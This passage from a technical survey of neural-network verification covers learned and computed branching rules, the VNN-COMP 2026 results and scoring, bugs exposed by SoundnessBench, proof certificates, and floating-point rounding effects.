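A restricted version of the GNN provides the best evidence that learning captures something hand-written scores don't. Lu and Kumar trained it without the values from the linear program, leaving mainly bounds, weights and biases, the kind of information BaBSR uses. On 260 properties of the base network, it still needed 31% to 52% fewer branches than BaBSR, depending on their difficulty, so it must have combined this information more usefully than BaBSR's formula does.

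However, BaBSR is no longer the strongest computed rule. FSB and lookahead recover some of the same information by trying splits. Davis and colleagues did not compare lookahead with the GNN, because learned rules need offline training and usually depend on the kind of data they were trained on. Swisa and Katz did not compare their rule with FSB or lookahead either, so these experiments do not show whether learned rules still have an advantage over the best computed ones. Lookahead could also use a learned rule to choose its shortlist.

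Computed rules are not trained, so they cannot fail because a new network differs from the networks they were trained on. But a computed rule that works well on one family of networks may still be a poor choice for another. In Marabou, Pseudo-Impact solved fewer ACAS Xu safety properties than BaBSR (107 against 145), but it solved more on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 units (405 against 370).

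Learning is most useful for verifying many similar properties of the same or closely related networks, because the training time is spread over many instances and the new problems are similar to the training problems. For a single property of an unfamiliar network, a computed rule is safer.

### Settings chosen for each instance

A verifier has many settings besides its splitting rule. α,β-CROWN, for example, can switch to integer programming on smaller networks or add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten its bounds. Choosing among such options resembles Charon's choice of abstract domain, except that Charon chooses again for every box. Ladner and colleagues report that each tool's developers supplied its settings at VNN-COMP 2026. Kaulen and Hoos have worked on automating the choice of settings for α,β-CROWN. Another approach is to build a verifier that needs little tuning.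 NeuralSAT's developers say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that their tool runs on a wide range of benchmarks without any tuning.

A verifier can also choose its settings by trying them on the instance itself. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different robustness property, in which an adversary may change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. FocusBranch groups these sets into parts, bounds each part as a whole, and splits it if the bound is too loose. Before the main search, it samples parts of different kinds, measures how often it can prove robustness for them and how long this takes, and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time.

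For example, suppose one plan starts with 1,000 large parts that take 0.01 seconds each, and the sample suggests that 10% will fail and need splitting into 20 smaller parts. If the smaller parts also take 0.01 seconds and all succeed, the predicted total is 10 + 20 = 30 seconds. FocusBranch would choose this plan over one that starts with 5,000 small parts that all succeed and takes 50 seconds. If the sample is misleading, the search takes longer than predicted, but the proof still has to cover every part.

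On fully connected networks, with five pixels changed, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate instances, against 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool. On convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%. Deng and colleagues also introduced new ways to split and bound the parts, so this comparison does not measure how much the choice of plan contributed. The sampling uses the instance to be verified, so it does not depend on transfer from other networks.

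### Learning when to give up

Instances that time out can use most of a verifier's total running time. Suppose 60 of 100 instances finish in 50 seconds on average and the other 40 run until a limit of 1,000 seconds. The total is 43,000 seconds, of which 40,000 are spent on instances that end without an answer. A rule that stopped 30 of those 40 instances after 100 seconds would save 27,000 seconds. Kaulen, König and Hoos presented a learned rule for early termination in 2025.

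Stopping early does not affect soundness as long as the verifier reports the instance as undecided. However, stopping too early loses an answer that a bad split might only have delayed. If the rule in the example also stopped two instances that the verifier would have solved, the user would have to decide whether saving 27,000 seconds justified losing those two answers. In VNN-COMP 2026, such a rule could not raise a tool's score, because unknown results and timeouts both earn zero points and there is no bonus for speed.

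## Comparison with complete solvers in competitions

Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with one complete solver, Reluplex, which solved few of their instances within the time limit. Complete solvers have improved since then, partly by adopting the bounds that incomplete verifiers compute. VNN-COMP has compared many kinds of verifiers every year since 2020.

### Integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Affine layers are already linear, so only the ambiguous ReLUs need such variables. For a ReLU with input z, output h and known bounds l < 0 < u on z, the usual encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

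h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · d, h ≤ z − l · (1 − d)

If d = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z and the unit is active. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h is zero and the unit is inactive. The verifier then uses a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi to find the smallest margin.

The solver begins by letting every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If the linear program gives a positive lower bound on the margin, the property is proved. Otherwise the solver picks one d, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continues with branch and bound.

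Any valid l and u lead to the same final answer, but tight bounds can spare the solver from examining many cases. In the XOR network on [0.3, 0.7]², let z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The margin is 1 + 2z − 4h. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, the relaxed constraints allow h to be at most 0.5z + 0.2, which is DeepPoly's upper line. The linear program then gives a bound of 0.2, which proves the property without splitting into cases. With the looser values l = −1 and u = 1, the constraints allow h to reach 0.5z + 0.5, and the bound falls to −1. The solver must then examine both d = 0 and d = 1 to reach the bound of 0.2.

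Better abstraction makes integer programming faster. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this on smaller networks by passing tight bounds from α-CROWN to an integer-programming solver.

On larger problems, computing bounds on a GPU can be much faster than integer programming. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reports that an extended α,β-CROWN was more than 100 times faster than Gurobi 10.0. The task was to check a network against many limits at once, such as the flow limits on thousands of power lines. Extra ReLU layers combined the checks into one problem by computing the largest violation, using the fact that the larger of two violations a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). The developers of the extension ran this comparison themselves, and part of the speedup may come from the hardware, because Gurobi used a CPU. Integer programming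 can still be faster on small networks, as it was in Lu and Kumar's tests on a digit classifier.

### SMT search in Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, looks for values of all the network's variables that satisfy every constraint and violate the property. Like Reluplex, it temporarily allows some ReLUs to have the wrong output and then tries to remove these errors. Its developers call the total error the sum of infeasibilities. If the linear constraints include h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the error of one ReLU is

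min(h, h − z)

which is zero exactly when h = max(z, 0).

To reduce the total error, Marabou assumes a case for each ReLU, either inactive or active. The error is h if the unit is inactive and h − z if it is active, so the total is linear and easy to minimise. In the XOR example, a counterexample needs 4h ≥ 1 + 2z. The smallest possible h is 0.05, at z = −0.4, and the smallest possible h − z is also 0.05, at z = 0.4. Neither error can reach zero, so there is no counterexample.

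When a network has many ReLUs, there are too many combinations of active and inactive states to try them all, so Marabou uses a local search that changes one ReLU's assumed state at a time. If the search fails, it splits a ReLU into its two cases. Marabou also uses linear relaxations to tighten the bounds on each neuron, and Shmuel and Katz added their multi-neuron constraints to this step. Davis and colleagues therefore describe both Marabou and α,β-CROWN as branch-and-bound verifiers, although Marabou uses SMT methods on a CPU and α,β-CROWN computes bounds on a GPU.

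### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

A branch-and-bound search can prove the same fact repeatedly in different branches. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which avoids some of this repetition with clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. These programs look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

NeuralSAT represents each ReLU by a Boolean variable that is true when the ReLU is active. It fixes these variables one at a time and uses abstraction to check whether a counterexample is still possible. When the check rules out every counterexample, NeuralSAT looks for the choices responsible and records a clause that forbids that combination.

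Suppose the search has made units a and b active and c inactive, and the states of a and c alone are enough for the bounds to exclude a counterexample. NeuralSAT records the clause "a is inactive or c is active". When the search later reaches a branch with a active and b inactive, the clause makes c active, and NeuralSAT doesn't have to compute a bound for the other case. If the network has 20 ambiguous ReLUs, this clause excludes a quarter of the roughly one million combinations. A clause that mentions all 20 ReLUs would exclude only one combination, so short clauses are much more valuable. NeuralSAT can also restart its search and use the learned clauses to avoid combinations it has already excluded.

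### Split constraints in β-CROWN

When α,β-CROWN splits a ReLU, each half of the problem gains a constraint on the ReLU's input, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. A linear-programming solver can use this constraint directly. CROWN, however, finishes by minimizing an affine function over the original input box, and the minimum may lie at a point that violates the constraint.

The XOR network shows the problem with the claim that its margin stays below 1.5 on [0.3, 0.7]². A proof needs a positive lower bound on

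0.5 − 2z + 4h

In the inactive half, h is zero and the expression becomes 0.5 − 2z. Its minimum over the whole box is −0.3, at z = 0.4. But the inactive half contains only points with z ≤ 0, so this bound is needlessly low.

β-CROWN adds the constraint to the function with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z ≤ 0 throughout the half, adding βz can only lower the function there. The minimum of the new function over the whole box is therefore still a valid lower bound for the half. It equals

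0.5 − 0.4 · |2 − β|

This is −0.3 at β = 0, 0.1 at β = 1, and 0.5 at β = 2, which is the true minimum on the half. The active half gives the same formula if β-CROWN subtracts βz instead.

Gradient ascent can tune β the way α-CROWN tunes its slopes, and every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. The method needs no linear-programming solver, so a GPU can process many parts of the search at once.

α,β-CROWN also has a counterpart to clause learning, a method called BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from branches that the search has already proved. If no counterexample has a active and c inactive, the verifier can add the constraint d_a ≤ d_c, where d_a and d_c are the variables of the integer program. It excludes the same combination as NeuralSAT's clause, but as a linear inequality that can also tighten the bounds.

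Because solvers have borrowed each other's methods, few now rely only on exact solving or only on abstraction. NeuralSAT prunes its search with bounds from LiRPA, the library that also computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, and α,β-CROWN uses integer programming on small networks. Since both tools combine exact solving with abstraction, we can't tell which approach is better from which tool solves more instances.

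### How VNN-COMP compares tools

In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers ran every tool on Amazon cloud machines. Each team chose one of three machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors but no GPU. Each benchmark was a set of related instances. Its proposer chose the time limits, which were supposed to total no more than six hours.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, which gives all benchmarks equal weight. One sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 instances, while a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems has 12. Solving one more instance of the smaller benchmark can add as much as 8.3 points to a tool's final score, compared with about 0.09 for an instance of safeNLP.

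Scores from different editions are not comparable because the rules, benchmarks and entrants have changed. The organisers standardised the file formats in 2021, raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and split the competition into regular and extended tracks in 2024. α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021. The other entrants in 2021 included Venus, a verifier based on integer programming, and Marabou, which returned in several later editions but not in 2026. The two best tools in 2026 both computed bounds on a GPU and used branch and bound, as did the best tools in 2025, according to Ladner and colleagues.

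The ACAS Xu benchmark gives a rough measure of progress over a longer period. Its 186 instances are based on Reluplex's original tests, which took between seconds and days, and some of which never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186, many of them in a few seconds. Faster hardware explains only part of the reduction from days to seconds.

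### An independent comparison on CPUs and GPUs

Competition entrants know the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) instead ran complete verifiers as a user would, without adapting them. They tested robustness properties of 79 image classifiers, 38 for CIFAR photographs and 41 for MNIST digits. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

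CPU and GPU tools were analysed both together and separately because comparing the two fairly is difficult. A GPU tool uses the whole GPU for one instance, whereas a CPU tool may need only one core. If a GPU tool takes 5 seconds per instance and a CPU tool takes 320 seconds on a single core, the GPU tool looks 64 times faster. But a machine with 64 cores can run 64 copies of the CPU tool and finish as many instances per hour.

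König and colleagues found that no verifier was best on all instances, among either CPU or GPU tools, and across different networks and sizes of permitted change. They also re-examined the VNN-COMP 2022 results and found that nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

A ranking doesn't show such differences, so they also measured what each tool adds to a group. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that the group can't solve without it. If tool A solves 90 instances and tool B solves 88 of those 90, B's marginal contribution is zero. The Shapley value averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group. B contributes 88 instances if it joins first and none if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is 44. The Shapley value therefore credits B for the instances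 it can solve alone, even though a user who already has A gains nothing from adding B.

These results favour running several verifiers in parallel on a new network and taking the first answer. The study covers only image classifiers and tools available by early 2023, so it does not show whether the best tools of 2026 complement each other as much.

### The 2026 results

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The table shows the four highest-ranked tools and three others that help to interpret the results. The "holds" column shows correct answers that no counterexample exists, although SobolBox's answers are not proofs.

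| Tool | Rank | Machine | Solved | Holds | Counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | GPU | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | GPU | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 3 | GPU | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | GPU | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | CPU | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
| nnenum | 11 | CPU | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 489.3 |
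| SobolBox | 12 | CPU | 559 | 204 | 355 | 450.8 |

PyRAT is the closest of these tools to Charon. It analyses networks with several kinds of zonotope, and it splits the input region on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks. PyRAT proved as many properties as α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, where networks have five inputs, but fewer on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images (88 against 127). This fits the earlier finding that input splitting works best with few inputs, although the two tools differ in many other ways.

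NeuralSAT is the leading tool with a search modelled on SAT solvers. It found fewer counterexamples than PyRAT but proved more properties. It would have finished ahead of PyRAT without the penalties for 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, which reduced its score on two benchmarks to zero. Their ranking, with PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth, is therefore weak evidence about whether clause learning or zonotopes work better.

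### Attacks and proofs in SuperSimple

SuperSimple runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits the problem, so its results come closer to isolating the effects of attack and proof. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties.

However, SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has recorded results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. On the 16 benchmarks with results from both tools, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs. The ratio of SuperSimple's count to the winner's rises to 93% for counterexamples and 34% for proofs.

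Two artificial benchmarks account for 61 of the 80 counterexamples by which SuperSimple still trailed α,β-CROWN. One was designed to hide counterexamples from attacks such as PGD, and the other encodes logical formulas as networks. On the other 14 benchmarks, which are more ordinary, SuperSimple's basic attack found 973 counterexamples, 2% fewer than the 992 found by α,β-CROWN, the best verifier.

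These totals depend heavily on safeNLP, which supplied 662 of each tool's counterexamples. Benchmark design also affected how many counterexamples PGD could find. For example, the developers of a power-system benchmark chose its limits so that a simple PGD attack would fail. SuperSimple found no counterexamples there, while α,β-CROWN found six.

Benchmark selection also explains part of the gap in proofs. The α,β-CROWN team excluded from its CIFAR-100 benchmark the images that CROWN alone could verify. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the remaining properties, and SuperSimple proved none. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting added almost no proofs there.

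Small networks give a fairer comparison because the GPU matters less. On safeNLP, where each network has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, SuperSimple proved 161 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 418. On ACAS Xu, they proved 54 and 139. In both cases, SuperSimple proved 39% as many as α,β-CROWN. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, so most of this difference probably comes from what α,β-CROWN does when the initial bounds fail to prove a property, which includes splitting, cutting planes and integer programming.

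Other entrants also differed much more in how many properties they proved than in how many counterexamples they found. Nine tools found between 898 and 1,182 counterexamples, but proved between 544 and 1,982 properties. One of them, n2v, had a GPU and found 1,045 counterexamples but proved only 632 properties. The results do not show whether attacks also made the proofs faster, because no tool ran both with and without its attack.

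### Search without sound bounds

On ACAS Xu, SobolBox's gradient-free search found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples, while SuperSimple's gradient attack found 38. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs instead of five, SobolBox found 203 and SuperSimple found 662. Two likely reasons for SobolBox's weaker result on safeNLP are the larger number of inputs and the limit of 20 seconds per instance. SobolBox typically took more than a minute to report that an ACAS Xu property holds.

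The competition credited SobolBox with 204 correct answers that a property holds, although the tool does not prove its answers. The rules award 10 points for a correct answer, with or without a proof, and deduct 150 for a wrong one, so unproved "holds" answers gain points on average if more than 15 in 16 are correct. Other tools found counterexamples to two of SobolBox's "holds" answers, so about 99% of them were credited.

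Both mistakes were in a benchmark of image generators, where the 300-point penalty exceeded the 190 points earned from 19 correct answers. SobolBox received credit for nine "holds" answers in that benchmark, one more than any sound verifier could prove, so no one has established that the ninth is correct.

### What a rank measures

Vibecheck came second, solving 98% as many instances as the winner and receiving no penalties for incorrect answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, integer programming, tuning of the ReLU slopes and a GPU-based branch-and-bound search.

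Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier that runs on a CPU and finished eleventh. Most of the techniques in Vibecheck were already public, so its result suggests that much of the difference in performance between verifiers comes from how many techniques they implement and how efficiently. Vibecheck's developers also had years of experience in the field and many benchmark instances from earlier competitions to test on. Someone without that experience or those benchmarks might not have achieved the same result with the same AI model.

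Rescaling also affects the final scores. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65 points overall, 39 of them from a traffic-sign benchmark where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. This difference of 14 instances, 0.4% of the regular track, accounts for more than half of the lead.

The entrants also help to choose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team, sometimes with partners, proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. These seven contain 30% of the instances. Brix, Müller and colleagues argue in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2023) that letting participants and industry propose benchmarks reveals which tools suit specialised problems. But a team also knows which problems its own verifier handles well. In 2026, Vibecheck nearly matched α,β-CROWN on most of these seven benchmarks, so familiarity alone cannot explain the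 winner's results.

The tuning can also carry over into research papers. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared their verifier with others using the scripts that each team had tailored to the competition's benchmarks. They chose a limit of 900 seconds because it let the tools reach scores similar to those in VNN-COMP 2022. Using these scripts is fair to the rival tools, because each runs with settings that its own developers chose, but it does not show how any of them would perform on a network that nobody has tuned them for.

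### Certified training and the remaining timeouts

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances of the regular track unsolved. Of these, 77 involved vision transformers, 63 involved large classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs, and 22 involved networks that had undergone certified training.

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that it is both robust and easier to verify. Adversarial training, an older method, runs PGD on each training example and reduces the loss, a measure of error, at the input that PGD finds. This loss can be lower than the worst loss in the region, because PGD may miss the worst input. Certified training also uses an upper bound on the worst loss, often from interval analysis. The networks in this benchmark used a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the two:

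(1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_interval

The true worst loss lies between L_attack and L_interval. A larger w makes the network easier to verify but usually lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. Certified training thus combines an attack with abstract interpretation before verification starts.

Verification remains difficult for some of these networks. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time.

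α,β-CROWN timed out more often when verifying robustness to smaller changes. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR photographs, it timed out on 6.6% of the properties of a seven-layer network and on 14.3% for a wider version. For changes of up to 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3% for both widths. This is probably because training for larger changes relies more on the interval bound, which makes the networks easier to verify but less accurate. On unchanged images, the two networks trained for smaller changes were 84% and 85% accurate, and the two trained for larger changes were 57% and 58% accurate.

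So many timeouts can make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that the narrower network classifies 66.0% of the images correctly under every permitted change, and that the wider one does so for 60.3%. If every property on which it timed out were true, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would be more robust.

Kaulen selected 60 of these properties for VNN-COMP, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple and these two solvers each found 11 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved none of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. On these networks too, the remaining difficulty is mainly in proving properties.

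### Transformers and language models

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

α,β-CROWN had more trouble with two vision transformers that have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their attention operation multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the verifier has to approximate these products as well as the activation functions. The α,β-CROWN team had already reduced the networks to two or three layers and replaced one of their standard operations with a simpler one. The team had also removed images that PGD could attack or that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 properties.

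In the safeNLP text benchmark, the verifier analyses a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input, not a language model. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark's developers generated variants with the same meaning and enclosed their numerical representations in a box. A proof covers every point in this box, but another rewording of the sentence could fall outside it.

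In *ZonoGPT*, Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), who also work on NeuralSAT, propose an abstract domain as a step towards verifying large GPT models. VNN-COMP 2026 had no GPT benchmark, so its results provide no independent evidence of how well verification works at that scale.

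## Tests with known answers and checks on wrong verdicts

Most VNN-COMP instances have no known correct answer. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues decide which is right by running the network on the submitted counterexample. If no tool submits a valid counterexample, every tool that reported "holds" receives points, even if its reasoning was unsound.

### Why agreement is not enough

The competition's vision-transformer benchmark excludes the images that PGD could attack, so another attack is unlikely to expose a false "holds" answer. In 2023, Marabou reported that all the benchmark's properties held, and no other entrant could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

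A similar pattern appeared in 2026, when ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, and its answers may all be correct. But on a benchmark of distorted digits, ACT was right on 65 of 72 instances and was penalized for the other seven, all of which have counterexamples.

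Agreement between several tools is better evidence than one tool's verdict, but tools often share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds, so one error in it can give all three the same wrong answer.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues avoid relying on other verifiers by choosing a counterexample first and then training a network to misclassify it. They draw a random input of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and assign it one of two classes at random. They then pick a point near a corner of the box around this input, changing every number by at least 98% of the maximum allowed, and assign that point the other class. Each network has ten inputs with a planted counterexample and ten without, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

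Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first pushes the wrong class to a lead of 0.01 at the planted point and no further, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find. The second trains the network to correctly classify the points that PGD produces around all 20 inputs.

The two aims conflict, and correcting the network at one point can break it at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the points that PGD found in the latest 300 rounds. In four test settings, this produced an average of between 5.8 and 10 hidden counterexamples out of 10, while training on only the newest points produced none.

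Zhou and colleagues then attacked each finished network with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each of 5,000 steps. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 remained hidden. In two networks they examined, these counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

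The property is false in all 206 instances, so a verifier that reports "holds" on any of them has a bug. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported "holds" on the same ten instances. All ten used networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean.

The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, which assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends. With two-pixel patches on a row of four pixels with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, this layout gives the means 1.5 and 3.5. If the patches advance by one pixel, the means are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and an analysis based on the first layout does not bound the network's real values. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have appeared to confirm the false proofs. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

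The 2023 version of Marabou marked 29 false properties as proved, 19 on vision transformers and 10 on a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors. However, neither tool proved any property, true or false, on the networks with average pooling, so they had few chances to be wrong there.

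Zhou and colleagues also tested how large a bug must be before the benchmark exposes it. They modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input region and the bounds on hidden units by a chosen fraction. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when this fraction reached 26% to 50%. The planted points lie in the outer 2% of the region, so a verifier that ignored the outer 10% would miss all of them. It would still have passed this test, presumably because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about the rest of the region. A second artificial bug, which discarded subproblems at random, caused a false proof only when it discarded at least 38% of them.

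VNN-COMP uses its own version of SoundnessBench. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid errors by never reporting "holds". The 2026 version had 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 others and Vibecheck for 39, while SuperSimple's PGD attack found none.

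The competition version consists mainly of fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers. All the real bugs that Zhou and colleagues found involved average pooling, tanh or transformers, so this version would probably have missed them.

### Logical formulas as networks

For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. The property to be verified is false exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct verdict is known for every network.

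A shorter formula shows how this works. No values of a and b satisfy all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". One network that encodes them has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable and two outputs:

y₁ = 1 − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

y₂ = Σᵢ (1/2 − |xᵢ − 1/2|)

Here sⱼ is defined as in Sälzer and Lange's encoding, so for the clause "a or not b" it is a + (1 − b). A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1, which means every clause holds, and y₂ ≤ 0, which means every input is 0 or 1. At (0.5, 0.5), every sⱼ is 1, so y₁ is 1, but y₂ is also 1. At each corner of the square, y₂ is 0, but one clause fails, so y₁ is 0. The property is therefore true, but a verifier cannot prove it by bounding the two outputs separately, because each condition can be met on its own.

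In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, answered all 100 of the benchmark's instances correctly. Its networks contain no pooling layers, so the benchmark could not have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers like these to score future competitions.

### Certificates for proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. To rely on a proof, a user must either trust the verifier or obtain a certificate, a record of the proof that a simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible because it is a large and complex library.

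Marabou's certificates rely on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If no values satisfy a set of inequalities, then some non-negative multipliers combine them into an impossible one. Take the XOR network on [0.3, 0.7]², with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1. A counterexample needs a margin of zero or less, and h₂ must stay below the upper line of its relaxation:

2z − 4h₂ ≤ −1

h₂ − 0.5z ≤ 0.2

Adding the first inequality to four times the second gives 0 ≤ −0.2, so no counterexample exists. The certificate for this step is the pair of multipliers 1 and 4. For inequalities written as Ax ≤ b, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists three conditions that a checker tests:

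λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0

where λ is the list of multipliers. A full certificate must also justify the upper line, which is valid only because z lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

If the verifier splits the problem, the certificate is a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes one that copies the verifier's search and has a list of multipliers at every leaf. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that the case at each leaf is impossible.

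The result is then only as reliable as the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a checker built into Marabou and recommends functional programming languages for writing checkers that researchers can prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first such certified checker, also for Marabou.

Rounding can affect certificates too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the solver that found them. If a solver returned 3.9999 instead of 4 in the XOR example, the terms in z would not cancel and the checker would reject the certificate.

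Certificates for verifiers that use abstraction are less developed. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which presents work in progress, splits the certificate into a proof that the property holds for a simplified network and a proof that the simplified network over-approximates the original. The implementation uses CORA for the abstraction and Marabou for the proofs.

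Charon's Algorithm 1 returns only the word "verified". It could also return the final boxes and the domain that proved each one. A checker would then repeat only the successful analyses and skip the attacks. This would expose errors in the search, such as a lost box, but the check would still depend on the abstract interpreter being correct.

ACT uses a weaker check that needs no certificate. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results lie within its computed bounds. If a verifier wrongly bounded h₂ in the XOR network by [0.1, 0.4], a single run at (0.3, 0.3), where h₂ is 0, would reveal the error. Like an attack, this check can find a mistake but cannot show that there are none.

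In 2026, NeuralSAT's developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer published *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

### Rounding in the deployed program

The dependence of floating-point results on the order of operations can reverse a verdict. Suppose the deployed program computes the margin as

16,777,216 + x − 16,777,216 − 0.5

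for x between 0.8 and 1. In real arithmetic this is x − 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the property is true. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a program that works from left to right loses x, just as double precision loses the 1 in 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, and computes a margin of −0.5 for every input. A program that first cancels the two large numbers gets the correct result. The same input is thus a counterexample on one machine and not on another.

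Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a small rounding error is enough to make a verdict wrong if the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to attack verified networks. For an existing network, they searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

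The violations in their first attack were near synthetic inputs, not original test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the distance a verifier had certified as safe around unaltered test images. The networks that Szász and colleagues built in 2025 exploit differences between computing environments, as in the example above.

Some verifiers, such as DeepZ, account for rounding errors in their bounds. PyRAT's developers claim that its analysis is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but they do not claim this for a GPU.

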